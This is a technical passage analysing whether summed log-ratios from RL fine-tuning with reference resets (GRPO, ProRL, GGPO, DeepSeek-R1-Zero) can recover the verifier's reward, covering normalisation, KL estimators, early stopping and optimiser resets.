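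The token formula also assumes that the model's tokens determine the whole response. Imagine a model that always calls the same tool, which returns a winning or losing result at random. The rewards differ, but training can't make the winning response more likely, so the log-ratio is zero in both cases. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives the term that the formula misses in such cases. This term is zero for the paper's own models, which solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, because the same code always returns the same output. It is also zero for responses that consist only of the model's text.

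### What a moving reference aims at

A sequence of exact segments is an instance of mirror descent, an optimisation method. Each step of mirror descent moves to the point that maximises a linear approximation of the objective around the current point, minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Here the points are policies and the distance is the KL divergence. Expected reward is already linear in the response probabilities, so the approximation is exact and each step lands on the Gibbs solution for the current policy.

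The penalty in mirror descent only controls the size of a step, and the quantity that the method maximises over many steps is the expected reward alone. Huang and colleagues give a bound on how quickly this happens. After K exact segments, the expected reward falls short of its maximum by at most

(β/K) log C,

where C is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the original model's chance of giving a best response. For the prompt with a 20% success rate, C is 5. The bound after three segments is 0.54, and the actual shortfall is 0.17 (own arithmetic).

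Xiong and colleagues conclude that the training target depends on the choice of reference. They trained their models in rounds on comparisons between solutions. They argue that if the reference stays fixed at the original model, every round optimises for the best policy near that model. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, every step is still small, but the steps accumulate and the training optimises unpenalised reward.

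They present this as a practical choice. A fixed reference helps prevent overfitting and the loss of skills outside the training domain, while a moving one allows larger gains within it. In their experiments, the moving reference did better on test problems from the training domain. They argue for what the moving reference optimises by analogy with mirror descent, and their theoretical analysis mostly concerns the fixed reference.

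This is consistent with the theorem, which makes the final model the optimum of a penalised objective. After K segments, the penalty for drifting from π_0 has weight β/K, which is positive for any finite K but approaches zero as K grows. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 segments with β at 0.001, the weight would be about 0.00004 (own arithmetic).

Zhang and Zhang also compare the two kinds of reference, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 8,000 updates. Replacing the reference every 160 updates, their default, gave an average score of 46.58% across five mathematics benchmarks, against 32.96% with a fixed reference. The difference between the two exact targets can't explain this gap. With their β of 0.01, one exact fit to the fixed reference would already have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by exp(100), enough to solve almost any training problem the model could solve at all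 (own arithmetic). The resets must therefore have helped because real training falls short of its targets.

As K grows, the original model loses its influence over how often the policy is correct, but it still determines the relative probabilities of the correct responses. Since all correct responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each exact segment multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the original model wrote one correct solution three times as often as another, the final model does too, however many segments the run had. In the limit, the probability of a wrong response goes to zero, and the policy is the original model restricted to its correct responses.

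Among policies that always answer correctly, exact segments lead to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model (own derivation). Expected reward alone would not single out this policy, because every policy that always answers correctly gets the maximum score, including one that has memorised a single solution to each problem. For a prompt that the original model solves with probability p, the divergence never exceeds log(1/p), so the final model's drift on that prompt stays limited however many resets there are. For the 20% prompt, the divergence is 0.93 after three segments and never exceeds 1.61 (own arithmetic).

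The same limit affects what one can learn from correct responses. As their combined probability approaches 1, the total log-ratio of each approaches log(1/p), which is 1.61 for the prompt that started at 20% and 0.22 for the one that started at 80%. After many segments, this total depends on how often the original model solved the problem and almost not at all on the size of the reward. The wrong responses still provide evidence about the reward because their log-ratios keep falling. After ten segments with β at 1, a wrong response to the harder prompt has a total log-ratio of −8.39, which gives the right difference of 10 from a correct response, but the final model writes such a response only about once in 5,500 attempts (own arithmetic).

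## The case that the sum records a training path

The composition theorem requires every segment to end at the Gibbs solution for the verifier's score, but GRPO's update would not reach that solution even with unlimited samples and steps. GRPO rescales the rewards by an amount that depends on how well the model already performs, and its drift penalty doesn't lead to the Gibbs formula. On this view, the summed log-ratios record the path training took on each prompt, and multiplying them by β/K does not recover the reward.

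### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0. In a large group of responses, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes out the resulting advantages. A correct response gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)), so the gap between them is

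1/√(p(1−p)).

The gap is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10%, and about 10 at 1%. The verifier's own gap is always 1.

Mroueh then works out where this leads if each round of GRPO reaches its exact optimum. The analysis leaves out clipping, uses the exact KL(π‖π_ref) as the penalty and keeps the original model as the reference throughout. In round n, the success rate from the previous round, p_{n−1}, fixes the advantages. The optimum is the Gibbs solution for those advantages, and the odds of success become

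p_n/(1−p_n) = p_ref/(1−p_ref) × exp( 1/(β√(p_{n−1}(1−p_{n−1}))) ).

Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero. Each round starts again from the reference with new advantages, so the rounds do not accumulate. If p_ref is 0.2 and β is 1, the success rate is 0.753 after the first round, then 0.717 and 0.697, and it settles at 0.681, compared with 0.405 using the verifier's own score (own arithmetic).

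Mroueh proves that any such resting point lies above p_ref. He also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with β at 0.1. Average test success rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate climbed quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on questions that the original model never solved. The distance from the predicted resting points shrank and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. These results support the general shape of the recursion more than its exact values, because at that β the recursion predicts near-certain success on every question that the original model solves with measurable frequency (own derivation).

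Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that, for a binary reward and a large group, the expected normalised GRPO gradient is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, not of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is also the gap in advantages.

### What a reset changes

Mroueh leaves a penalty towards the previous policy to future work, but it is possible to place resets on top of his recursion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run refreshed π_old 25 times within each 400-step segment, so suppose that each segment is long enough for the recursion to settle. Segment k then takes π_{k−1} as its reference and ends at a success rate p_k for which

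log( p_k/(1−p_k) ) − log( p_{k−1}/(1−p_{k−1}) ) = 1/(β√(p_k(1−p_k))).

All correct responses to the prompt share one log-ratio in that segment, and all wrong ones share another. The left-hand side is the difference between the two. Over K segments, the total difference is

(1/β) Σ_k 1/√(p_k(1−p_k)),

where the theorem would give K/β (own derivation). The table applies the formula to three prompts over three segments. β is 5, which keeps the success rates away from 1, and the theorem predicts 0.2 per segment and 0.6 in total (own arithmetic).

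| Original success rate | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Total | Total × β/K | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 2.17 | 3.62 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 2.10 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.55 | 87% |

A correct answer was worth exactly 1 on every prompt and in every segment, but converting the totals with β/K would give values of 3.62 on the hardest prompt and 2.10 on the middle one. The contributions shrink on the 2% prompt as its success rate rises towards one half, and grow on the 60% prompt as its success rate moves away from one half.

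Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. The earlier rule for segments with different penalties therefore still works, but each prompt has its own β_k in each segment. If every segment were exact, one could calculate these values by measuring the original success rate and running the recursion forward. However, the criterion requires a single b for all prompts, and there would still not be one.

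The theorem's composition also fails if the verifier's score is replaced with the arcsine function that GRPO actually climbs, because that function has a different slope at each reset, while expected reward keeps the same slope as the policy moves. On the 2% prompt, three segments at β = 5 end at a success rate of 15.2%, but one segment at β = 5/3 ends at 11.7% (own arithmetic).

### How much the group size limits the distortion

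These calculations assume very large groups, but ProRL usually sampled 16 responses per problem. In a group of 16 with one correct response, the gap in advantages is 4.1, the largest possible for that group size. If all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1−p)^G, where G is the group size.

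The next table shows how this affects the distortion. An ordinary policy gradient would give the same expected update if the verifier's score were multiplied by the factor in the third column (own derivation).

| Success rate | Gap, very large group | Average factor, groups of 16 | Groups that give no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.85 | 19% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 3.73 | 85% |

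As the success rate approaches zero or one, the factor approaches √15, or about 3.87. With binary rewards and groups of 16, normalisation therefore distorts the scale by a factor of about two at most. This is much less distortion than the large-group formula implies, and someone who only wanted a rough estimate of the reward might accept it.

During real training, many success rates are intermediate, where the factor varies. At the values of β that laboratories use, this variation would vanish if every segment reached its exact optimum. With β at 0.001, wrong responses would become so rare that the factor would be 3.87 on every prompt, and each segment would again contribute equally (own derivation). But long before that point, practically every sampled group would contain only correct responses and produce no update.

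A hard prompt can have a large factor and still move the model only a little. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's gradient has an upper bound proportional to √(p(1−p)), which approaches zero as the success rate p approaches zero.

### Rewards with more than two values

Normalisation has no comparable limit when rewards are continuous, like ProRL's scores for code. If two of four responses to a programming problem pass no tests and the other two pass 10%, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if the better two had passed every test. The log-ratios therefore can't show whether training rewarded a complete solution or one that passed only 10% of the tests.

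In a very large group, the advantage is still a linear function of the reward for any one prompt. A response that passes half the tests gets an advantage halfway between that of a response that passes none and that of one that passes all of them, so only the reward's unit of measurement is lost. In small groups, the spacing between advantages changes too. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two responses per group, the advantage is 1 for the better response and −1 for the worse, whatever the margin. If a model passes 0%, 50% or 60% of the tests equally often, the expected advantages of those results in groups of two are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so a ten-point improvement counts as much as a fifty-point one (own arithmetic).

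*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measures a related shift for rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers within the group. At one group size, its calculation predicts that normalisation lowers the final share of the best answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. At another group size, normalisation made almost no difference. These figures don't apply to ProRL, because an ordinary verifier gives no diversity bonus, but they show that a trained model can end close to the altered target.

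### The penalty's own formula

Suppose a team removes the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The penalty still prevents GRPO from reaching the Gibbs solution, because its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π). Vojnovic and Yun work out which policy an update of this kind leaves unchanged, again without clipping. For every response to which that policy gives positive probability,

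π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × β/( λ − A(y) ),

where A(y) is the response's expected advantage and λ is β plus the average advantage under the policy. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so λ equals β. The Gibbs formula would have exp(A/β) in place of the fraction.

The two factors are close when A is small compared with β, but they separate as A approaches β because the fraction grows without limit. A policy can be stationary only if each response it still produces has an expected advantage below β, so a small β forces the success rate close to 1. For a question with two possible answers and a large group, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer has a probability of at least 1/(1+β²). This lower bound is 99.8% at a β of 0.04, the default in a widely used software library when they wrote.

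Groups of two with a binary reward isolate the effect of the penalty. The expected advantage is 1−p for a correct response and −p for a wrong one, so the gap is always 1 and normalisation causes no distortion. In Vojnovic and Yun's solution for this case, each segment replaces the success rate p with √p when β is 1. The table gives the difference between the log-ratios of a correct and a wrong response. Under the theorem, each segment would contribute 1 and the total would be 3 (own arithmetic).

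| Original success rate | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 4.35 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 2.89 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 2.18 |

Multiplying exponentials of rewards gives an exponential of the summed rewards, but fractions of the form β/(λ−A) do not combine this way. The product of β/(λ₁−A₁) and β/(λ₂−A₂) has a term A₁A₂ in its denominator, so it depends on more than the sum of the two advantages.

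At a realistic β of 0.001, an exact segment on the 20% prompt gives a difference of 8.5, while the Gibbs solution gives 1,000. Multiplying 8.5 by β would suggest that a correct answer was worth 0.0085 (own arithmetic).

The formula also distorts the spacing between rewards. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference and score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the engineers subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. With β at 0.001, the stationary log-ratios keep the order of the rewards, but they differ by 0.69 between the first two responses and by 7.3 between the last two (own arithmetic).

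Vojnovic and Yun also describe how to fix this. Reweighting the penalty by π_θ/π_old turns it into the intended KL(π‖π_ref), and if GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, the solution has the Gibbs form again. The objection therefore applies to particular implementations of GRPO, including the one in the first ProRL.

### Where the estimator sits

Vojnovic and Yun treat a response as a single choice, but training code computes the penalty token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines this token-level computation. Let u be the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The k1 estimator is −log u, and k3, which GRPO uses, is u − 1 − log u. Both have the correct value on average.

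Their gradients depend on where the code puts them. When the weights change, the estimate for each sampled token changes, and so does the chance of sampling that token. Code that puts the estimator directly into the loss captures only the first effect. Code that subtracts it from the reward captures only the second. Shah and colleagues work out all four combinations:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Behaviour in training |
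|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | That of KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero, so no penalty, only noise | Sometimes unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | That of KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, on text the policy wrote | Stable |

The last column comes from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with several values of β. To isolate the penalty, Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. With β at 0.05, putting k1 in the reward outperformed putting k3 in the loss on both models. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology, and for Llama it was 15.9% and 3.7%, respectively.

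They couldn't explain the difference in scores. Models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the starting model by one measure of divergence, and models trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy, but neither fact accounts for the difference. The experiments show that the choice of estimator changes the trained model. They don't test a sum over resets, because the reference was the starting model in every run.

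However, moving k1 into the reward is not a safe fix for GRPO itself. Yao and colleagues show that adding the penalty to the reward before normalisation changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which alters the objective. This setup collapsed in their experiments. They instead compute the advantages without the penalty, then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. Later tokens are included because an early choice affects what the model writes next and so how much drift it accumulates, an effect that GRPO's penalty ignores.

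ProRL v2's k2 estimator has the right gradient at each token but, when used in the loss, also leaves out that token's effect on the KL divergence at later tokens. At a stationary point, β times a response's log-ratio then equals the reward, minus a constant for the prompt, plus β times the sum of the KL divergences at each step of that response (own derivation). The last term differs between responses, so ProRL v2 comes closer to the Gibbs formula but does not match it.

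Under the token-by-token penalty, correct responses to a prompt also no longer all share one log-ratio, as they have so far. With k3 in the loss, a stationary policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by β/(β − a), where a is the change in expected reward from writing that token (own derivation, ignoring clipping and length normalisation). In the earlier example, where a model picks a good method 20% of the time and a poor one otherwise, one segment with β at 1 gives a correct solution a log-ratio of 0.65 by the good method and 0.95 by the poor one. The Gibbs solution gives 0.70 to both (own arithmetic).

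### Keeping the order and giving up the scale

Someone interpreting the sum can answer most of these objections by making a weaker claim. With a binary reward, correct responses have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage at every success rate between 0 and 1. If the penalty acts on whole responses, each segment that reaches its stationary point raises the probability of all correct responses to a prompt by one factor and lowers that of all wrong ones by another. This holds for both Mroueh's solution and Vojnovic and Yun's. Adding the segments' log-ratios preserves the order, so the total ranks every correct response to a prompt above every wrong one, with a gap whose size depends on the prompt.

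That is enough for some purposes. An investigator who suspected that training had rewarded a particular trick could compare responses to the same prompt with and without the trick and check which had gained more probability, without knowing β or the number of resets. Vojnovic and Yun's formula also preserves the order for continuous rewards if the group is very large, because a higher reward always means a higher advantage.

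Because GRPO applies its penalty token by token, the summed log-ratios are not even guaranteed to rank responses as the verifier does. Suppose that at the end of a segment with β at 1, a model solves a prompt 5% of the time. One response takes a step that raises its chance of success to 95%, then fails at the last token. Another succeeds through ten steps that each add 9.5 percentage points. The single-token formula makes the failed response 5.1 times as likely as under the reference, and the successful one only 2.7 times (own arithmetic). The example is contrived, and nobody appears to have measured how often such reversals occur in long chains of reasoning.

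Where the ranking holds, the size of the gap adds little information. If all correct responses to a prompt share one log-ratio and all wrong ones share another, the gap equals the change in the log-odds of success between the original and the final model. For a prompt that goes from 20% to 47%, it is about 1.26, whatever the values of β and K. Sampling answers from both models and counting the correct ones would give roughly the same figure. The gap shows how much the model improved on the prompt, but a strong reward with a strong penalty could have produced the same improvement as a weak reward with a weak penalty.

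## Whether each segment gets close to its optimum

The calculations so far, for both the Gibbs solution and GRPO's stationary policies, assume that each segment runs until the policy stops changing. In practice, engineers end a segment after a fixed number of steps or when a validation score falls. If the policy is still changing at that point, the log-ratio depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the choice of problems as well as on the reward and β. Converting the log-ratio into a reward then fails, even for an algorithm with the right target.

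### What an early stop does to the log-ratio

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this kind of training as a choice among a few good and bad answers. In that model, the KL penalty pulls the log-odds of success back towards the reference at a rate of β times the distance. Suppose that the reward pushes the log-odds up at a constant rate, and measure training time t so that they would rise by 1 per unit of time without a penalty. A higher learning rate or more updates means more time in this sense. After time t, a segment has separated correct from wrong responses by

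(1 − exp(−βt))/β

nats (own derivation). A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so a separation of 1 nat multiplies the odds of a correct response by 2.72. With unlimited time the separation reaches 1/β, as the Gibbs formula requires. When t is much shorter than 1/β, the separation is almost exactly t, and β hardly matters. The table stops three segments at t = 10 and then converts their log-ratios as if they had reached the optimum (own arithmetic).

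| β | Separation at the optimum | Separation at t = 10 | Reward gap it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.001 |

The true reward gap is 1 in every row. The three models are nearly identical, and their implied rewards differ by a factor of about 100 only because the conversion multiplies by β.

Stopping early can also give different log-ratios to responses that earned the same reward. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter per response and is trained by plain gradient ascent on the expected reward. Each update moves a response's parameter in proportion to the response's current probability. Suppose also that one correct solution has probability 0.15, another has 0.05, and a single wrong answer has 0.80. A first update with step size 1 raises the log-probability of the common solution by 0.08 nats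 relative to the rare one, and by 0.28 nats relative to the wrong answer (own arithmetic). The verifier gave both solutions a reward of 1, so the 0.08 difference comes entirely from how often the model already wrote them.

### How far an exact segment would have to go

If a segment reaches its optimum exactly, the log-ratios of correct and wrong responses differ by 1/β for a reward gap of 1. That difference is 100 nats at a β of 0.01, 1,000 at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's β of 0.001, and 10,000 at ProRL's β of 0.0001. Even a difference of 100 nats multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 10⁴³.

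Each segment has few updates in which to approach its optimum. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a smaller experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same β and reset interval as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. To cover 1,000 nats in 400 steps, training would have to add 2.5 nats per step, multiplying the odds of success by about 12 each time (own arithmetic). It would have to do this on every prompt, although each step used only 32 questions.

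On-policy training, which learns from the model's own samples, also runs out of wrong answers. If ProRL ran for 2,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, it sampled about 8 million responses. Once a prompt's log-odds of success reach 16, the model answers it wrong about once in 9 million attempts. The run would probably never sample a wrong answer to that prompt, and the reward would stop changing the policy long before 10,000 nats (own arithmetic).

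ProRL's data filter provides more direct evidence. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the filter dropped prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed. If one segment at β = 0.0001 had reached its optimum exactly, a model that had solved a problem once in a billion attempts would then solve it every time. The filter would have removed every mathematics and science problem that the model could solve at all, and the model would have had nothing to learn from the others. Yet the second run used the same setup as the first, and validation scores kept improving. The first run therefore almost certainly ended far from its optimum on many prompts, either because it stopped early or because a network of that size could not represent the optimum (own inference).

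### What published KL values can show

The 10,000 nats and the KL divergence in a training log measure different things. With a binary reward, the KL divergence of an exact solution is at most log(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate, however small β is. The 10,000-nat separation comes from the wrong responses, which an exact policy almost never writes, so they hardly affect the average. The KL divergence can therefore be low whether a segment reached its exact solution or barely moved.

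A high reading is more informative. *ProFit* (2026) plots the KL divergence during reinforcement learning, which climbs to about 0.17 when training starts from a base model and stays below 0.05 when it starts from a fine-tuned one. If these are per-token averages, which training software often logs, the base model's final responses, at about 6,400 tokens each, have drifted by roughly 1,100 nats. No plausible success rate makes log(1/p) that large, so most of the drift would have to come from changes that a binary reward can't explain. If 0.17 is instead the total for a whole response, it matches the exact optimum for a prompt that the reference already solved 84% of the time (own arithmetic).

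*Scaling Up RL* plots the KL divergence across all eight ProRL runs, but its text gives no values. A value would help only if we also knew the response length, the averaging rule and the success rates on the same prompts.

A segment can also miss its optimum without stopping early. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage run that kept its original reference at a β of 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until the KL divergence was close to zero, and scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving much. The team then dropped the penalty for its released models. The policy's return to the reference is hard to reconcile with such a small β, which suggests a very weak pull on any single token. The penalty may pull in a consistent direction while noisy reward updates partly cancel. Such a segment could run much longer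 without approaching the Gibbs solution.

### Resetting the reference with everything else fixed

Zhang and Zhang compared fixed and reset references using three algorithms, starting every run from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with β set to 0.01. They scored the final models on 1,506 benchmark problems, using 32 responses per problem.

The algorithms use the reference differently. In GRPO, it appears only in the KL penalty. AGRO, an earlier method, and GGPO, the one that Zhang and Zhang propose, both work with the adjusted reward

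R_i = r_i − β log( π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) ),

which is the same for every response to a prompt when the policy is the Gibbs solution. AGRO reduces the variance of R within a group. For a group of m responses, GGPO reduces

β log( (1/m) Σ_i exp(R_i/β) ) − (1/m) Σ_i R_i,

which is zero only when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. AGRO and GGPO therefore aim at the Gibbs solution directly, unlike GRPO with its altered target.

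| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64† | 42.40 | 42.48 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 45.07† | 43.86 |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 46.58† | 44.96 |

The scores are percentages. A dagger marks a mean over three runs with different random seeds, and the other six cells come from one run each. The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.2 points for each of the three averaged settings. GRPO's changes of 0.24 and 0.16 points are too small to interpret, but GGPO's gain of 13.6 points is far larger than the variation across seeds.

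GGPO's gain may not show that its segments compose as the theorem describes. When Zhang and Zhang removed the reference from GGPO's weights, leaving only the rewards, the model scored 45.12%. Most of the gain from resetting therefore also appears without a reference in the weights, which suggests that an old reference was lowering GGPO's score (own inference).

The weights offer a possible mechanism. At a small β, GGPO gives the most weight to correct responses whose probability has risen least relative to the reference. In a group of eight with four correct, it lowers the probability of a correct response once its log-ratio exceeds a kind of average of the other three correct responses' log-ratios by 0.85 nats (my calculation from the paper's condition). Such differences can build up over the whole run if the reference is fixed, but a reset sets them to zero.

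In appendix D.5, Zhang and Zhang measure drift over whole responses in the training batches from the last 800 updates. AGRO's average log-ratio was 19.2 nats with a fixed reference, 3.8 with resets every 160 updates and 6.6 with resets every 320. GGPO's averages in the same three settings were 6.0, 0.6 and 0.7. Zhang and Zhang consider GGPO's lower figures consistent with a stronger tie to the reference.

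These averages can also show whether the policies were near the optimum, because the training batches contained only groups with both correct and wrong responses. At the Gibbs solution with β = 0.01, the log-ratio of each wrong response would be 100 nats below that of each correct one. A single wrong response among eight would lower the group's average by 12.5 nats, making it negative unless the reference policy solved the problem less than about once in 270,000 attempts. All six averages are positive, so these policies were far from the optimum on the problems they were still training on (own derivation).

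The time model above explains AGRO's drift better than GGPO's. Doubling the segment length increases AGRO's drift by about three quarters, roughly as expected if training stopped early. GGPO's drift hardly grows, so it may have settled into a balance set by its weights, at a small fraction of the Gibbs separation.

In separate runs with β at 0.1, Zhang and Zhang report average group losses of 0.619 with a fixed reference and 0.531 with resets. A segment that reached its optimum exactly would have a loss of zero. A policy that hadn't moved from its reference would have a loss of 0.67 on a group with one correct response in eight, 0.43 with four correct and 0.11 with seven (own arithmetic). After thousands of updates, both reported averages were still higher than an unchanged policy's loss on groups with four or seven correct responses.

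Changing β didn't help much either. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 should make the exact separation ten times as large, but GGPO's score with resets only rose from 46.58% to 46.78%. As β approaches zero, GGPO's weights approach a limit that doesn't depend on β. Two runs with different small values of β can therefore make nearly the same updates and end with nearly the same log-ratios, even though converting those log-ratios into rewards would multiply them by very different coefficients.

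### The two changes in ProRL's hard resets

Zhang and Zhang's resets kept the optimiser state, whereas ProRL's hard resets also cleared it. *Scaling Up RL* contains no experiment that resets the reference policy without clearing the optimiser state, or the reverse.

Clearing the optimiser's state can change training by itself. AdamW divides its average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's size. Right after a reset, both come from a single gradient, so each weight moves by about the full learning rate. Later, when the gradients are mostly noise, they partly cancel in the average. With a common setting that keeps 90% of the old average at each update, the typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate (own derivation). A reset therefore starts with unusually large steps and discards any momentum that was carrying the model in a bad direction. Either effect could end a decline, and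 neither involves the KL penalty.

To separate the causes, one would restart training from the same weights in four ways: with only a new reference, with only a cleared optimiser, with both, and with neither. Each would need several seeds, because an unstable run might recover by chance. The engineers also changed other settings at some resets. In runs 6 and 7, for example, they doubled the responses per prompt to 32.

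GRPO's row in the table gives some reason to suspect the optimiser. In those runs, resetting the reference alone made no visible difference, even though β was a hundred times as large as ProRL's and the reset therefore had a stronger penalty to relieve. But the runs trained a base model on short mathematics responses, and the fixed-reference run had not broken down, so they are weak evidence about a run whose validation scores have just collapsed.

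The confound affects the summed log-ratio as well as the question of credit. If clearing the optimiser changed the path of the next segment, that segment's log-ratio includes the effect, and so would a reward calculated from it.

### What theory guarantees for imperfect segments

Zhang and Zhang also prove that resets can improve the reward when segments miss their optima. Their Proposition 2 compares two ways of answering a prompt. One draws N responses from the original model and keeps the best. The other picks one of the K segments at random and draws a single response from the model at its end. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first can beat the second by at most

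(β log N)/K + √( 4βC e^D L / (1 − 1/m) ).

L is GGPO's loss averaged over the segments, m is the group size, and C limits how much more likely certain responses can be than under the policy that generated the training data. D limits how much r/β minus the log-ratio can vary among responses to the same prompt.

The first term shrinks as resets accumulate. With N = 16, β = 0.01 and 50 segments, it is only 0.0006. The second term depends on how well training fitted each segment, and its factor e^D can be very large. If a policy has barely moved, D is about 1/β, or 100, and e^D is about 10⁴³ (own arithmetic). The bound is then useless, because rewards never exceed 1.

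Theorem 3 applies to the final model and assumes a reward of 1 or 0. It guarantees that the final model's expected reward is within a chosen margin, plus a fitting error, of that of a comparison policy, such as the best of N draws from the original model. The full statement requires β to be at least 2H + 1, where H is the maximum response length in tokens, so the experiments' 2,048-token limit would require a β of at least 4,097. A segment that reached its optimum exactly would then separate correct from wrong responses by only 0.00024 nats, which training might well achieve. But for N = 16 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 28,000 segments, compared with 50 in the experiment (own arithmetic). Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that the theorem's settings may not be the ones that work best in practice.

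The fitting error grows quickly with the number of resets. Let Δ_k be how far segment k's result falls short of the best value of its own penalised objective. The reward bound contains the term

(2π²C⋆/β) ( Σ_k √Δ_k )²,

where π is the circle constant and C⋆ limits how many times as often the comparison policy succeeds as the original model. If every segment has the same shortfall Δ, the squared sum is K²Δ. Doubling the number of segments makes this term four times as large, so each segment's shortfall must fall to a quarter to keep the same guarantee. This is a worst-case limit, and a real run may do much better.

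Even a strong guarantee on reward would leave the log-ratios uncertain, because expected reward depends only on the total probability of correct responses. Suppose that the original model writes each of four correct solutions with probability 0.05, and that the final model is always correct. If each segment reaches its exact optimum, each solution ends up with a probability close to 0.25 and a log-ratio of about 1.61. A final model that writes one solution 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time earns the same reward. Its log-ratios are 2.97 for that solution and −1.61 for the other three (own arithmetic), which makes it look as if training had penalised three correct solutions.

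Such departures lower the penalised objective only slightly at ProRL's β, where a policy 100 nats from the optimum scores 0.01 below the maximum.

### How the errors add up

For segment k, let

u_k(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π_k(y|x)/π_{k−1}(y|x) ).

This is the adjusted reward at the end of the segment, and it is constant across a prompt's responses if the segment was exact. With a fixed reward and β, averaging over the segments gives

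(β/K) log( π_K(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − (1/K) Σ_k u_k(x,y)

for any run, exact or not (own derivation). The error in the inferred reward is therefore whatever variation remains across responses after averaging the u_k.

Independent errors partly cancel across segments. If each of 26 segments adds a random error of 1 nat to a response's log-ratio, the total error is typically about 5 nats, while an exact signal would grow in proportion to the number of segments. Errors from stopping early do not cancel, because every segment falls short of its optimum. If β is 0.001 and each of 26 segments separates correct from wrong responses by 0.5 nats, the total is 13 nats where the theorem requires 26,000. The inferred reward gap is then 0.0005 (own arithmetic), and adding more segments like these would not change it.

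If every segment had covered the same fraction of the distance on every prompt, the sum would still be proportional to the reward, and a single correction would restore the scale. But a segment may include one problem several times and another not at all. Side effects can also accumulate. If each segment also made short solutions 0.5 nats more likely than long ones, the sum would show as strong a preference for brevity as for correctness, even though the verifier never rewarded brevity.

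Zhang and Zhang's best-performing schedule gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The original model answered 19.2% of the benchmark problems correctly, and the GGPO model from one run with resets every 160 updates answered 46.6%, an increase of 1.30 nats in log-odds. Fifty segments that each reached their optimum exactly, at a β of 0.01, would have produced a separation of 5,000 nats. Multiplying 1.30 by β/K gives an inferred value of 0.00026 for a correct answer that actually earned 1. This estimate is this report's own calculation and uses average scores on problems outside the training set.

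## Whether the reward stays the same between resets

Zhang and Zhang used the same reward throughout, while ProRL's engineers changed the scoring, the problems and the sampling during training. *Scaling Up RL* describes hard resets as an opportunity to introduce new data and rewards.

| Run | What changed | What the change affects | Hard resets mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start: four domains, 8k-token limit, 16 responses per problem | – | – |
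| 2 | Nothing | – | One, at the start |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Prompts | None |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that do not terminate | Reward | None |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per problem | Sampling | Two |
| 8 | 16k-token limit, back to 16 responses | Reward, prompts and sampling | None |

The engineers ended run 3 when responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model kept repeating its answer and never produced the token that ends a response. They used the penalty in runs 4 and 5 to correct this. *Scaling Up RL* does not report the penalty's size or whether it continued after run 5.

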